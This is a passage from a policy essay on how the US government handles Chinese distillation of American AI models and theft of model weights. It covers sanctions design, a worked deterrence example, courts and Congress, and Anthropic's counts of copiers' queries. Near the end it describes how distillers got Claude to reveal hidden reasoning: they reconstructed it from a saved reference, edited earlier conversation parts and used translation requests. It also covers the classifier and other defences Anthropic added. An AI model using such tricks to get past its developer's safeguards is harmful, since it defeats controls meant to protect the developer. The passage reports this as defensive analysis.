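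Some recent evidence suggests that safeguards against distillation can slow a competitor. Z.AI missed the planned November 2026 release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) quotes an unnamed person familiar with the matter who blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards. This is one anonymous source on one model, and a company that misses a deadline may prefer to blame outside causes. The delay also came nearly two years after Sacks said he expected results within months.

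Other evidence points the opposite way. Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), published nine days before the news about Z.AI, describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures and other documents. Reuters found that Chinese organisations were using American models' answers in increasingly sophisticated ways. Both findings can be true, since a developer may collect fewer answers and use them better. Fedasiuk agrees that developers have the main responsibility for stopping distillation, and calls their interfaces "embarrassingly porous". But a defence only stops the copier from gaining. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that companies cannot impose the penalties needed to change copiers' incentives, and a copier that fails loses almost nothing by trying again.

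### Reasons that observers have supplied

Outside lawyers and analysts have offered several other explanations or justifications for the administration's restraint. Some may be its real motives, but none is an official reason.

Just Security argues that discretion gives the president bargaining power. A president who may impose sanctions can also defer them, make them depend on what the other side does, or combine them with diplomacy. A mandatory trigger with no exceptions rules out all three, but Congress can require penalties and still let the president waive them. The 2023 trade-secrets law, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, allows a waiver if the president notifies Congress and gives reasons. More importantly, a threat gives leverage only if the other side believes it. Washington had discretion over distillation long before NSTM-4, and it has obtained no public concession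 in return for holding back.

Uncertainty about who copied what is a better reason to keep a pledge open-ended. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, compared separating unauthorised distillation from legitimate use to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack", in an Associated Press story that Broadband Breakfast published as *Trump Administration Vows Crackdown on Chinese Companies 'Exploiting' AI Models* (2026). Bessent said in July that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, but Brockman said the same week that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's. Fedasiuk points out that the evidence so far has come from the victims' own investigations, and proposes that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre learn to verify attacks independently. Automatic punishment based only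 on a developer's accusation would be reckless, because the developer competes with the company it accuses.

But doubts about the evidence are a reason to investigate, so they do not justify leaving the pledge to investigate open-ended as well. The amount of doubt also depends on the question, since it is much easier to prove that a company ran false accounts than to prove what its model learned from them.

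Chan also suggested in April that Trump might not want to "rock the boat" before meeting Xi Jinping in Beijing in May. Chan was inferring a motive, and later events suggest that the administration does not always hold back before a meeting. In November it tightened its chip restrictions the week Trump was due to visit China, while officials prepared for a possible Chinese response, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). Officials may still worry more about sanctioning a famous Chinese company than about imposing a rule on data centres. But Trump and Xi had already met in May and September, and the United States is hosting the G20 in December. With meetings this frequent, waiting until after the next summit could delay action indefinitely.

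The November rule also shows that fear of retaliation doesn't always prevent action, although the rule did not penalise anyone for distillation, and Beijing has specifically threatened to retaliate against such penalties. Retaliation would do serious harm, and a drafter should assume that some of it will fall on industries with no interest in AI. Schelling had this kind of harm in mind, because it makes punishment unattractive once the theft has happened. If Beijing knows that threatening countermeasures will always stop the United States from acting, it has good reason to threaten them. Beijing may also do some of what American users fear from Washington. Uren reported that Beijing was considering export limits on Chinese open-weight models, which would deprive American startups of future models even without American sanctions.

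The effect on American cloud companies is another reason for care. Just Security, responding to industry objections, explains that an Entity List designation would force cloud providers, companies that resell access to models and the platforms that host them to screen customers for links to a listed developer. A property freeze would also affect payments, hosting and licences. These burdens depend on how much warning the companies get. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the order of 12 June against Anthropic cut off businesses in allied countries overnight. The official who issued it had very wide discretion. A firm rule with a published trigger, a period for winding down contracts and ready-made licences for harmless dealings would be easier for cloud companies to manage than an open-ended power that could be used without warning.

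### Reasons for firmness

The main argument for a firm pledge is deterrence. Just Security supports discretion but still concludes that legal powers "will not deter further distillation campaigns until deployed or credibly threatened". A firm pledge can make a threat credible before the government has punished anyone, which matters most for companies that have not yet started copying. It also gives people who do business with a copier a reason to be careful. A Singapore reseller of accounts might ignore an American official's post on X, but it would probably read a rule that put resellers on the Entity List within 90 days of a finding.

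Developers and their customers also need to plan. A developer deciding whether to spend $50 million on checking customers' identities would want to know whether the government will act on the evidence those checks produce. If it doesn't expect the government to act, it may collect only what it needs to close an account, leaving the government with less evidence if it later wants to impose sanctions. Banks and investors face similar decisions about Chinese developers.

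As of early December, a Chinese developer that had ignored every American warning about distillation since 2024 would have been right to do so. Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface as early as 2024, according to an earlier article in Just Security. Sacks publicly described "substantial evidence" of distillation in early 2025. Yet the first major American response to the companies' complaints was the memorandum of April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model 'Exploitation' by Chinese Rivals* (2026). In July, Uren said the administration "seems certain" to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List to protect American models, but by early December it had listed none over distillation.

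Scholars disagree about how much a weak record harms later threats. Daryl Press, in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), studied crises before and during the Cold War and found that leaders judged threats by their opponents' current power and interests, and paid little attention to whether those opponents had kept their word. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo, in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), used data on many more disputes and found that countries that had backed down were more likely to be challenged again. Neither work covers sanctions on companies. If Press is right, the government could become credible fairly quickly by giving itself an obvious interest in acting, for example through a statute. If Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo are right, it would also have to carry out a threat or two.

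A government that has not used its existing powers may also miss the deadlines in a firm pledge, and a missed deadline is more visible than an unused option.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows how these considerations fit together. All the numbers in it are invented.

A foreign company has been distilling an American model and is deciding whether to continue for another year. Continuing would bring it a gain of $G$. The American government identifies it as a copier with probability $p$, and sanctions would cost it $L$. Once identified, the company faces sanctions with probability $c$ if it continues and $s$ if it stops. $s$ may be above zero because the government can punish past copying.

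Continuing is worth $G - pcL$ on average, and stopping is worth $-psL$. The company stops if stopping is worth more, which means

$$G < p \times L \times (c - s)$$

The size of the penalty and the chance of being caught both matter, but they are multiplied by the difference that stopping makes. Suppose $G$ is $40 million and $L$ is $500 million.

| Design | $p$ | $c$ | $s$ | $p \times L \times (c - s)$ | Does the copier stop? |
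|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable threat that depends on stopping | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | $125 million | Yes |
| Automatic punishment of past copying | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | $0 | No |
| Open-ended threat that nobody believes | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0 | $5 million | No |
| Firm duty to investigate, discretion over punishment | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.05 | $100 million | Yes |

Automatic punishment of past copying fails here because it makes $c$ and $s$ equal. The company will suffer the same sanctions whatever it does next, so it may as well keep the $40 million. Although $p$ rises to 1 once the government has identified the company, the right-hand side is still zero, and doubling the penalty would not change that.

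The same rule works well on a company that has not started copying. It faces no sanctions if it stays out, so $s$ is zero, and the expected penalty for starting is 0.5 × $500 million × 1, or $250 million. If copying would bring a gain of $40 million, the company will stay out. The rule therefore makes most sense before copying is widespread. By September 2026, American agencies had named six Chinese companies, which have no reason to stop if they are certain to be punished either way.

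An open-ended threat fails if nobody believes it, because $c$ is close to zero. The drafter has kept every option, including forgiving a company that stops, but forgiveness is worth little to a company that doesn't expect punishment.

Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) observes that "one more step and I shoot" deters only if it comes with an assurance that the speaker won't shoot if the other person stops. A firm rule can include that assurance. If the law imposed sanctions only on companies that continued after a warning, $c$ would be 1 and $s$ would be 0, and the expected penalty would be $250 million even for a company that was already copying. But officials would have to distinguish a company that had stopped from one that had hidden its accounts better. If they could not, they would punish both or neither, and $c$ and $s$ would converge again. Mistakes about who is copying have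 a similar effect, because a company that expects false accusations whatever it does gains less from not copying.

The formula also helps assess Sacks's argument. In the example, with $p$ at 0.5, stopping has to lower the chance of sanctions by at least 16 percentage points. If better defences cut the gain from distillation to $10 million, a reduction of four points would be enough. Company defences therefore make a modest threat more effective, so they are a poor reason to have no threat.

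Weight theft happens once, so after a company has copied the file, there is little left to bargain over except how it uses the model. The threat has to deter the theft beforehand, which favours a firm penalty for the act itself. Even a firm penalty may be too weak if the thief is unlikely to be identified. If a stolen file saved the thief $200 million in training costs, and every identified thief faced a $500 million penalty, a one in ten chance of being identified would make the expected cost only $50 million. Raising that chance to one in two would raise the expected cost to $250 million, enough to deter the thief. Sanctions on companies may also have little effect if the thief is an intelligence service.

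None of these quantities is known for a real company. A state might also compensate a developer for its losses, which would reduce $L$, or officials in Beijing might forbid the developer from appearing to give in to American pressure. The example is useful for comparing designs, but not for setting the size of a penalty.

### Firm about the finding, flexible about the penalty

A drafter can avoid most of these problems by being firm about investigation and reporting and keeping discretion over punishment. For distillation, such a pledge might read:

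> Within 90 days of receiving evidence from a developer, the Secretary of Commerce shall determine whether a foreign company used fraud to access a model in order to copy it. Within 30 days of finding that it did, the Secretary shall name the company, publish a summary of the evidence, and impose a penalty or explain why not. The Secretary shall lift a penalty once the company has shown for a year that it has stopped.

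The compulsory investigation raises $p$ for every copier at once. The discretion in the last step lets the government keep $s$ low for a company that stops, wait until after a summit, or choose a penalty that spares American users. The duty to explain is meant to keep $c$ above zero, since an official who must publish a reason for doing nothing needs to have one. The deadline runs from the arrival of evidence, so the government can't miss it simply because an intrusion took four years to discover.

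Under the 2023 trade-secrets law, naming a company triggers the penalty, and the first sanctions came more than three years after the law took effect. There may have been several reasons for the delay, but under such a law, officials who don't want to impose a penalty have a reason not to name the company. A discretionary penalty removes that reason, so the government may be more willing to put names and facts on record. The Model Theft Act is close to this design, though it doesn't require the president to explain a decision not to freeze a company's property.

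Public findings can reveal how an agency learned of a campaign, so the pledge should allow a classified annex, as long as the public part is detailed enough for the accused company to answer. Beijing may also retaliate just because a company was named publicly. An official who wants to avoid trouble could find the evidence "inconclusive" every time, so Fedasiuk's proposal for independent verification matters more under this design than under a purely discretionary one.

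For theft of model weights, the drafter should make the last step closer to automatic punishment. The pledge could require a penalty unless the president waives it in writing, because a company that knowingly takes or runs a stolen file has no innocent explanation and no campaign to stop.

Congress has tried the mixed design elsewhere. The Global Magnitsky Act of 2016, which authorizes sanctions for human-rights abuse and corruption, lets the leaders of certain congressional committees ask the president whether a particular foreigner is responsible for a serious abuse. The president must answer within 120 days and say whether sanctions will follow, but remains free to impose none. In October 2018, senators used this provision to ask who was responsible for the disappearance of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi, who had been killed in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul. The Trump administration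 sanctioned 17 Saudis that November. But when the deadline came in February 2019, it did not give the senators the determination they had requested, and said the president had discretion to decline.

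## Who can hold a government to its pledge, and how companies and lawmakers judge it

The senators who got no answer about Khashoggi could complain but could not make the president reply. An AI developer waiting for government help against theft is in a weaker position, because it has no vote on an agency's budget or on the nominees to run it.

### Courts

Most US presidential orders end with a paragraph stating that they create no right or benefit "enforceable at law or in equity" against the United States. "At law" refers mainly to claims for money, and "in equity" to court orders that make someone act or stop acting. NSPM-11 contains a version of this clause, so a developer that wants the partnerships promised in section 4(c) can't bring either kind of claim.

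If hackers copied a developer's model weights in March, and the developer later learned that the NSA had known of the plan since January, the developer could not sue the government for breaking its promise of a partnership. A negligence claim would probably fail too, because federal law bars suits against the government over officials' discretionary judgements, and deciding whom to warn usually counts as one.

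The clause does not cancel rights that come from other sources. If the NSA had signed a contract to warn the developer within 48 hours, the developer could sue for breach. Even then, secrecy might defeat the claim. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court granted neither side relief because deciding who was at fault would have exposed military secrets.

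A statute gives outsiders a better chance, especially if it is firmly worded. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that judges can order an agency to take a specific action that the law requires, but not to do a better job in general. A judge could therefore order an agency to publish an overdue list but not to "protect American AI". The person suing must also have suffered an injury that the order would help repair. Under *FEC v. Akins* (1998), being denied information that a statute entitles the public to see can sometimes count as such an injury. A developer might use that argument if Congress passed the Model Theft Act and the government failed to publish the required list of attackers. It would have much more trouble getting a court to order sanctions, because courts rarely review a decision not to punish someone else.

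A company can challenge a government penalty in court much more easily than it can challenge the government's failure to protect it. In March 2021 a federal judge blocked the Pentagon from treating the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi as a military company, and the Pentagon removed it from its list two months later. An official deciding whether to sanction a copier therefore knows that the copier may sue over sanctions, while the developer it copied almost certainly can't sue over inaction.

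British courts offer slightly more, because they can hold a public body to a clear, unqualified promise. This is another reason to ask for firm wording. But the courts tend to defer to the government on national security. In 1984 the House of Lords accepted that staff at the intelligence agency GCHQ could normally have expected consultation before the government banned their unions, but still ruled for the government. A British developer could meet the same obstacle if GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre broke a promise to it.

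### Congress, auditors and the public

If the courts can't help, most of the pressure has to come from Congress. Congress can apply it most easily by requiring reports, but agencies often send them late. The Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act required the State Department to tell Congress every six months who had helped those countries obtain weapons of mass destruction and certain missile technology. The department then had to sanction the violators or justify not doing so. Al-Monitor (2015) reported that the department was three years late with some of these sanctions, and that Congress heard about violations from 2011 only in December 2014. Critics accused the Obama administration of delaying to protect its nuclear negotiations with Iran.

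The sample pledge in the previous section requires officials to "impose a penalty or explain why not". They can avoid both by never finishing the report, so anyone drafting such a pledge should also specify what happens if it doesn't arrive.

A lack of money could keep the government from meeting its pledge. NSPM-11 makes its duties "subject to the availability of appropriations", which partly restates the law, since federal officials may not spend money that Congress has not provided. But the phrase also lets officials who do nothing say that Congress set no money aside, even though the NSA and the Energy Department could pay for partnerships from their existing budgets if they considered them important enough. A developer whose model has been stolen may find that promised investigators never arrive, or leave when the money runs out.

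Congress can also withhold money until an agency cooperates. In the defence act of December 2025, it withheld a quarter of the travel budget of the defence secretary's office until the Pentagon handed over video of its strikes on boats. It could do the same to an agency that was required to give it a list of those who steal AI models.

Hearings take less effort but also achieve less. A committee chair can call officials to testify and subpoena them if they refuse, but a chair from the president's party may not want to. Officials can also offer to answer only in a closed session. Chairs get more out of a hearing, or even a letter, when they already have the facts. In the sanctions case, Ed Royce, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had commissioned an audit from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. The committee's press release,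 *Chairman Royce Demands Obama Administration Comply with Law*, describes how he then used the findings to demand answers from Secretary of State John Kerry.

A committee could ask the GAO to check whether any section 4(c) partnerships exist. The GAO has long had trouble getting information from intelligence agencies, so it would be able to examine the Energy Department's share of the work more easily than the NSA's. A drafter who wants an effective audit should assign at least part of the work to a civilian agency.

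Anyone can also request records under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency normally has 20 working days to respond, and if it refuses, the requester can sue without showing any harm. So a developer that has no right to a partnership can still sue for documents about whether partnerships exist. However, agencies may withhold classified material and companies' trade secrets, and the NSA can refuse to confirm or deny that it has any relevant records. A request to the Energy Department for only the number of agreements signed under section 4(c), without names or contents, would have a better chance, though it might still take years.

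### The 2023 trade-secrets law as a test

President Biden signed the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act on 5 January 2023. Its Democratic sponsor, Senator Chris Van Hollen, said that people who steal American technology were "officially on notice" (*President Biden Signs Van Hollen Legislation to Curb IP Theft*, Senator Van Hollen's office).

The U.S. Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023) is worded about as firmly as American laws get. The president "shall" report to four congressional committees within 180 days, and at least once a year after that, on foreigners involved in significant trade-secret theft. The president must then penalize the companies in the latest report or waive the penalties.

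The first report under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act was due on 4 July 2023. Nunnenkamp, Rymland-Kelly and Cinelli (2024) found in *US Intellectual Property-Based Sanctions Could Be Imminent* that the date passed without any indication that the government would use the law. The second deadline passed too. Biden didn't give the job to the State Department until 19 July 2024 (White House, *Delegation of Functions and Authorities Under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act*, 2024). For the eighteen months before that, the duty belonged to "the President", and no agency was responsible for it.

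The government imposed the first sanctions on 24 February 2026, nearly 32 months after the first deadline, against the Russian broker Operation Zero and two linked parties. It has used the law against eight people and organisations in almost four years, including the five Chinese entities in the Ding case. No report appears to be public, and the law does not require publication. But the penalties apply to entities named in the latest report, so the State Department presumably sent Congress at least one before the February sanctions.

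The department seems to have done no more than the minimum. The Treasury's sanctions office (OFAC) published the penalties on Operation Zero in *Cyber-related Designations; CAATSA* (2026) and those on MiraclePlus's investment vehicles in *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026). Both list the same five penalties: a property freeze and bans or limits on loans, currency transactions, bank transfers and investment. Neither uses the Entity List. In October the office also issued a licence for winding down dealings with some of the entities, so other companies can get time to adjust even when a penalty is compulsory.

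Although the law says "shall", two administrations missed its deadlines, and it is hard to see who could have sued them. Steptoe's *The Trump Administration Targets Trade Secret Theft* suggests that the yearly report gives officials a reason to use the law at least once a year. The missed reports of 2023 and 2024 count against that, although the two rounds of sanctions in 2026 fit it better. The wording did keep the power available until an administration wanted to use it.

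In both cases prosecutors had already won a conviction. Peter Williams, a former manager at an American defence contractor, had pleaded guilty to selling hacking tools that ended up with Operation Zero. King & Spalding note that he received 87 months in prison on the day of the sanctions. The sanctions on Ding came about a month after his sentence. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the law does not require a conviction. But if the State Department prefers to wait for prosecutors, the law may do little about distillation, because nobody appears to have been charged with it.

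The law can help a developer whose weights or know-how are stolen because it covers theft by any method, including an employee with a memory stick, and it covers a company that benefited when it "should have known" about the theft. A foreign firm that bought a stolen weight file from a broker could face sanctions even if it hacked no one. The law does not cover a thief who is in the United States, because it counts anyone there as an American person, so only the courts could punish Ding himself.

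The law also seems to cover older thefts than lawyers expected. Nunnenkamp and colleagues worried that each report could cover only thefts from the previous year. Ding took his last files in December 2023, and the sanctions came almost three years later. The State Department therefore either reads the law more loosely or treats a company that still profits from stolen files as a current beneficiary. Covering older thefts matters because a developer may not discover an intrusion for years.

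The developer's main difficulty is getting the process started. King & Spalding point out that the law gives victims no formal way to report a theft, so the developer must persuade the State Department to take an interest. It must also show that the theft poses a "significant threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy, a phrase that Steptoe considers open to interpretation. The law expires in January 2030.

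### What the developers want

Anthropic made the clearest early request in March 2025, while the White House was preparing its AI Action Plan. It asked for classified channels between AI developers and the intelligence agencies, faster security clearances for developers' staff, and new security standards for AI infrastructure. By June 2026, the Action Plan and NSPM-11 had taken up most of these requests, but not faster clearances. Neither document committed the government to deliver any of them to companies.

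By early 2026, distillation had become a larger part of the companies' case. Toner told the Senate that Anthropic had reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic called for a joint response from developers, cloud companies and policymakers. In May, during President Trump's trip to China, it published a policy paper that presented distillation as a key challenge in competition with China, according to *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026).

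OpenAI and Google have been less consistent. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, OpenAI described the copiers' methods as a "maturing ecosystem", and Google reported a similar campaign without naming anyone. Yet in July both companies, unlike Anthropic, signed Nvidia's letter against premature restrictions on open models.

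All three companies would gain if the government hindered cheaper Chinese competitors, so their estimates of the threat need independent checking. Google's position is more mixed because it sells its own models, but its cloud business also sells access to other companies' models. CNAS found that the big American cloud platforms offer open-weight models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, and that the platforms' strategies do not depend on any one developer staying ahead.

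The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all three, is an obvious place to compare evidence. According to Just Security, Bloomberg reported in April that the companies were sharing little about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed. The White House had promised in NSTM-4 to help companies coordinate, and antitrust guidance would be an easy way to show its commitment.

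Guidance would not solve the whole problem. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share prompts or answers with the model's developer. CNAS warns that commitments like this may keep developers from seeing much of the evidence of distillation. Only the cloud companies and their customers can change those contracts, and a bank that chose Amazon for its privacy may not agree to a change.

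The developers' public comments are a poor guide to how satisfied they are, because companies that depend on the government may not say everything they think. The developers sell to the government, and since June they have also depended on its goodwill when they release new models. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026), published in Defense One, describes technology companies pitching ideas to keep federal contracts flowing.

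### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic has more reason than most companies to be careful about what it tells the government. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026), its dispute with the government began when the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

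The courts have disagreed about this. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

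The government has reason to worry about a supplier that could change the behaviour of a model its army depends on. But the dispute makes the promised partnerships awkward. Two of the four officials responsible for section 4(c) are the head of the Pentagon and the director of the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon. If Anthropic accepted their help, it would show its weakest defences to a department that is arguing in court that the company cannot be trusted. The government could use a frank report about a disloyal employee to argue for keeping the designation. Other developers can see this risk and may share less.

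Despite the dispute, the government has taken Anthropic's side against copiers, both in July's accusation against Moonshot and in the September advisory. These statements did not require Anthropic to give up anything, including new secrets to the Pentagon. Threat warnings to the company might continue for the same reason, but joint attack exercises would be much harder to arrange.

A signed agreement could reduce the problem by forbidding agencies to use what they learn when they make purchasing decisions, regulate or sue. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a precedent. It generally stops federal agencies from using threat information that companies share with them to regulate those companies' lawful activities. The developer could also choose to work mainly with the Energy Department.

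Congress could settle some of this itself. According to MeriTalk, a Congressional Research Service report of 31 July on the disputes with Anthropic gives lawmakers options including more oversight, new legislation, and waiting for the courts. Waiting is bad for security, because a developer that doesn't know how the case will end has good reason to postpone a partnership.

### How lawmakers and policy institutes judge the pledges

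In April 2026 the House Select Committee on China concluded in a report that American deterrence was not working. The report warned that companies would keep treating serious violations as "a tolerable cost of doing business", according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, which attributes the report to the Foreign Affairs Committee. The Select Committee recommended heavier civil and criminal penalties.

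The finding is plausible, but it is more about chip smuggling than distillation, since the passage lists exporters, brokers and freight intermediaries. The committee also found a large grey market in access to American models. Programmers had made about 11,000 modified copies of two public collections of tools for rerouting requests, and leading offers of Claude access on the Chinese shopping site Taobao showed 50,000 transactions. Many of those buyers presumably just wanted to use Claude, so the figures are better evidence of weak access controls than of theft.

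The committee also had a stake in the conclusion, because its chairman, John Moolenaar, is a sponsor of the Model Theft Act, and a finding that penalties were too weak supported the bill. Xiao Qian, a Chinese security scholar, wrote in the South China Morning Post that the report reflected a "hardening view in Washington", whether or not the evidence fully supported it.

In July Moolenaar introduced another bill, described in Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bill would toughen penalties for trade secret theft* (2026). It would treat every company based in a designated adversary country as an arm of that country's government under economic espionage law. The bill could not apply to Ding retroactively, but under such a law prosecutors could have relied on his intention to benefit his own Shanghai company. The bill would also remove the distinction that the judge thought mattered between spying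 for a government and stealing for a start-up.

Moolenaar has been more positive about chips, calling the November rule on remote access "an important step" in Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Other lawmakers criticised the administration's overall AI strategy as "ad-hoc", Tucker reported on 5 August in an article about secret safety measures that the White House was working out with companies. Their criticism was not specifically about theft, but it fits the government's use of a memorandum, an export order and a post on X within three months.

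The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) made the most specific criticism of NSTM-4. It called the memo a meaningful first step but said it had no link to export controls on chips, did not address copiers who rent American chips abroad, and gave no detail on how the government would hold copiers to account. IAPS asked the White House to state publicly which legal powers it would use, and suggested the Entity List and the 2023 trade-secrets law. IAPS does not sell models, but it has an interest in seeing the government adopt its proposals.

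The November rule on remote access to chips has since dealt with one of the three gaps. But by early December the government still had not said which powers it would use against copiers.

IAPS also wanted changes to the Model Theft Act. The bill would let companies report attacks confidentially to the Commerce Department, but it does not expressly allow the department to pass those reports to the officials who decide on sanctions. The House committee had already moved the main assessment from the State Department to Commerce, so one department would at least handle both the reports and the assessment. IAPS also wanted the yearly assessments to continue for five years instead of three.

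Its boldest proposal is that once officials identify a copier, the law should treat that copier as connected to "significant theft of trade secrets". This would help bring copiers under the 2023 law, and could turn an optional penalty into one the president must impose or waive. It would also settle by statute a question courts have not decided, and a company that had only broken a developer's terms of service might then count as a trade-secret thief. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank that generally favours light regulation, warns that badly drafted measures could criminalise ordinary academic testing of models. Sokhansanj wants policymakers to find out first how much distillation adds to the threat.

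Just Security sees more value in reports and lists than most of these critics do. It argues that a public list would hold copiers to account even without sanctions, and that yearly assessments would let Congress check whether penalties followed. The argument is sound as long as the assessments are delivered, but the record of the 2023 law suggests they might not be.

### Signs that a government is keeping its pledge

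Outsiders can learn a fair amount from five things, even if most of the work is classified.

| Sign | The government is delivering | The government is letting it drop | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named officials | An agency names a person whom developers can call, and replaces them if they leave | Each agency refers questions to another | Four officials and no lead under section 4(c); no agency under NSTM-4 |
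| Money | A separate line in a budget request | The agency cites "existing resources" but gives no figure | No sum in either text |
| Deadlines | The agency says that it met the date and how many companies joined | The date passes in silence | No public word on section 4(c) since 3 October |
| Reports | They arrive on time, with names and evidence | They arrive late or are entirely classified | A joint advisory in September, which no pledge required |
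| First cases | A penalty for distillation, or a developer that confirms it received help | Officials repeat that penalties are "on the table" | Two rounds of sanctions under the 2023 law; none for distillation |

Funding and first cases deserve the most weight because they require the government to commit resources. The president's next budget request, legally due on 1 February 2027, will be the first since NSPM-11. If protecting AI developers has become a priority, the public budgets of the Energy and Commerce Departments should show some sign of it. The intelligence budget is mostly secret, so the lack of a visible line for the NSA would mean little.

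A single case can mislead observers about a government's commitment, because prosecutors may have already done the work, as they did with Operation Zero, or officials may have chosen a small company that nobody would defend. A second case against a larger target would be stronger evidence, particularly if officials brought it during trade talks with Beijing.

Silence about section 4(c) is hard to interpret, but the congressional intelligence committees can ask for the details in private. If committee leaders from both parties then said publicly that the partnerships existed, developers would have better evidence than any announcement from the agencies.

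## Measuring whether theft declines

A government can appoint officials, fund them and sanction a few companies for copying models without reducing theft. Memoranda, advisories and sanctions are outputs, but developers care about outcomes: fewer attempts to copy their models, less material taken, and slower progress by companies that rely on copying. The US government produced many outputs in 2026, but the evidence on outcomes comes almost entirely from AI companies, and nearly all of it concerns distillation.

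### Counting the copiers' queries

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, gave the first detailed count. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, made through a total of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic traced the exchanges by comparing internet addresses, technical details of the requests and the servers involved, and other companies confirmed some of the findings. The technical details of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic did not publish the records, so outsiders cannot check the totals.

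Sixteen million exchanges through 24,000 accounts averages about 670 per account, which someone who uses a chatbot at work might reach in a month or two, so limits on single accounts fail to catch such a campaign. If Anthropic had allowed each account 100 exchanges a day, the campaign could still have finished in a week. A limit of five a day would have stretched it to more than four months but driven away ordinary customers.

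The average number of exchanges per account varied widely between companies. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, and a limit on exchanges per account might have slowed it down. Against the other companies, a developer does better to look for what the accounts have in common. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns.

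The next count was much higher. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers seven Chinese developers and gives totals for five of them. The daily averages below are calculated from those totals.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
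| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total. The two counts cover different companies and periods, and Anthropic had been improving its detection, so they don't show that distillation grew twelvefold. If Anthropic caught one exchange in ten before February and eight in ten afterwards, for example, the true totals would be 160 million and about 240 million, an increase of about half.

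Alibaba's case shows how hard it is to set a baseline. Anthropic had earlier accused the company of 28.8 million exchanges in six weeks, a daily rate less than half the one in the table. Alibaba may have sped up, or Anthropic may have linked more accounts to it, but an outsider cannot tell which.

The totals also combine different kinds of exchange. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and the totals include these. Z.AI used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already taken. The totals also miss copying in which the copier sends no queries. For example, Anthropic found that SenseTime, another Chinese developer, had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

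The number of banned accounts is an even weaker measure, because resellers replace the accounts they lose. Anthropic had banned tens of thousands by October, according to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. But when Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

How long an account lasts is a more useful measure. Anthropic now bans some accounts within two hours of the start of an attack. At its peak, Alibaba made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through about 3,500 accounts, or roughly 36 an hour from each. If every account had lasted only two hours, Alibaba would have needed about 42,000 new ones a day to keep up that pace.

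### What the new defences changed

On 12 October, Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that "early evidence" suggested new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 per cent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes the company as saying, more specifically, that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted was "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". Reasoning tokens are the text a model writes while working through a problem, before it answers.

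Claude normally shows customers a summary of this text and returns a coded reference to the full version. Moonshot and DeepSeek had found a way around this. They saved the reference, opened a new session and persuaded Claude to turn it back into the full text. Anthropic responded with several changes:

- With its newer models, accounts created after 31 August can no longer edit the part of a conversation that comes before the reasoning, which was a common way to make Claude reveal it.
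- A classifier (a program that sorts requests) blocks other tricks, such as asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language.
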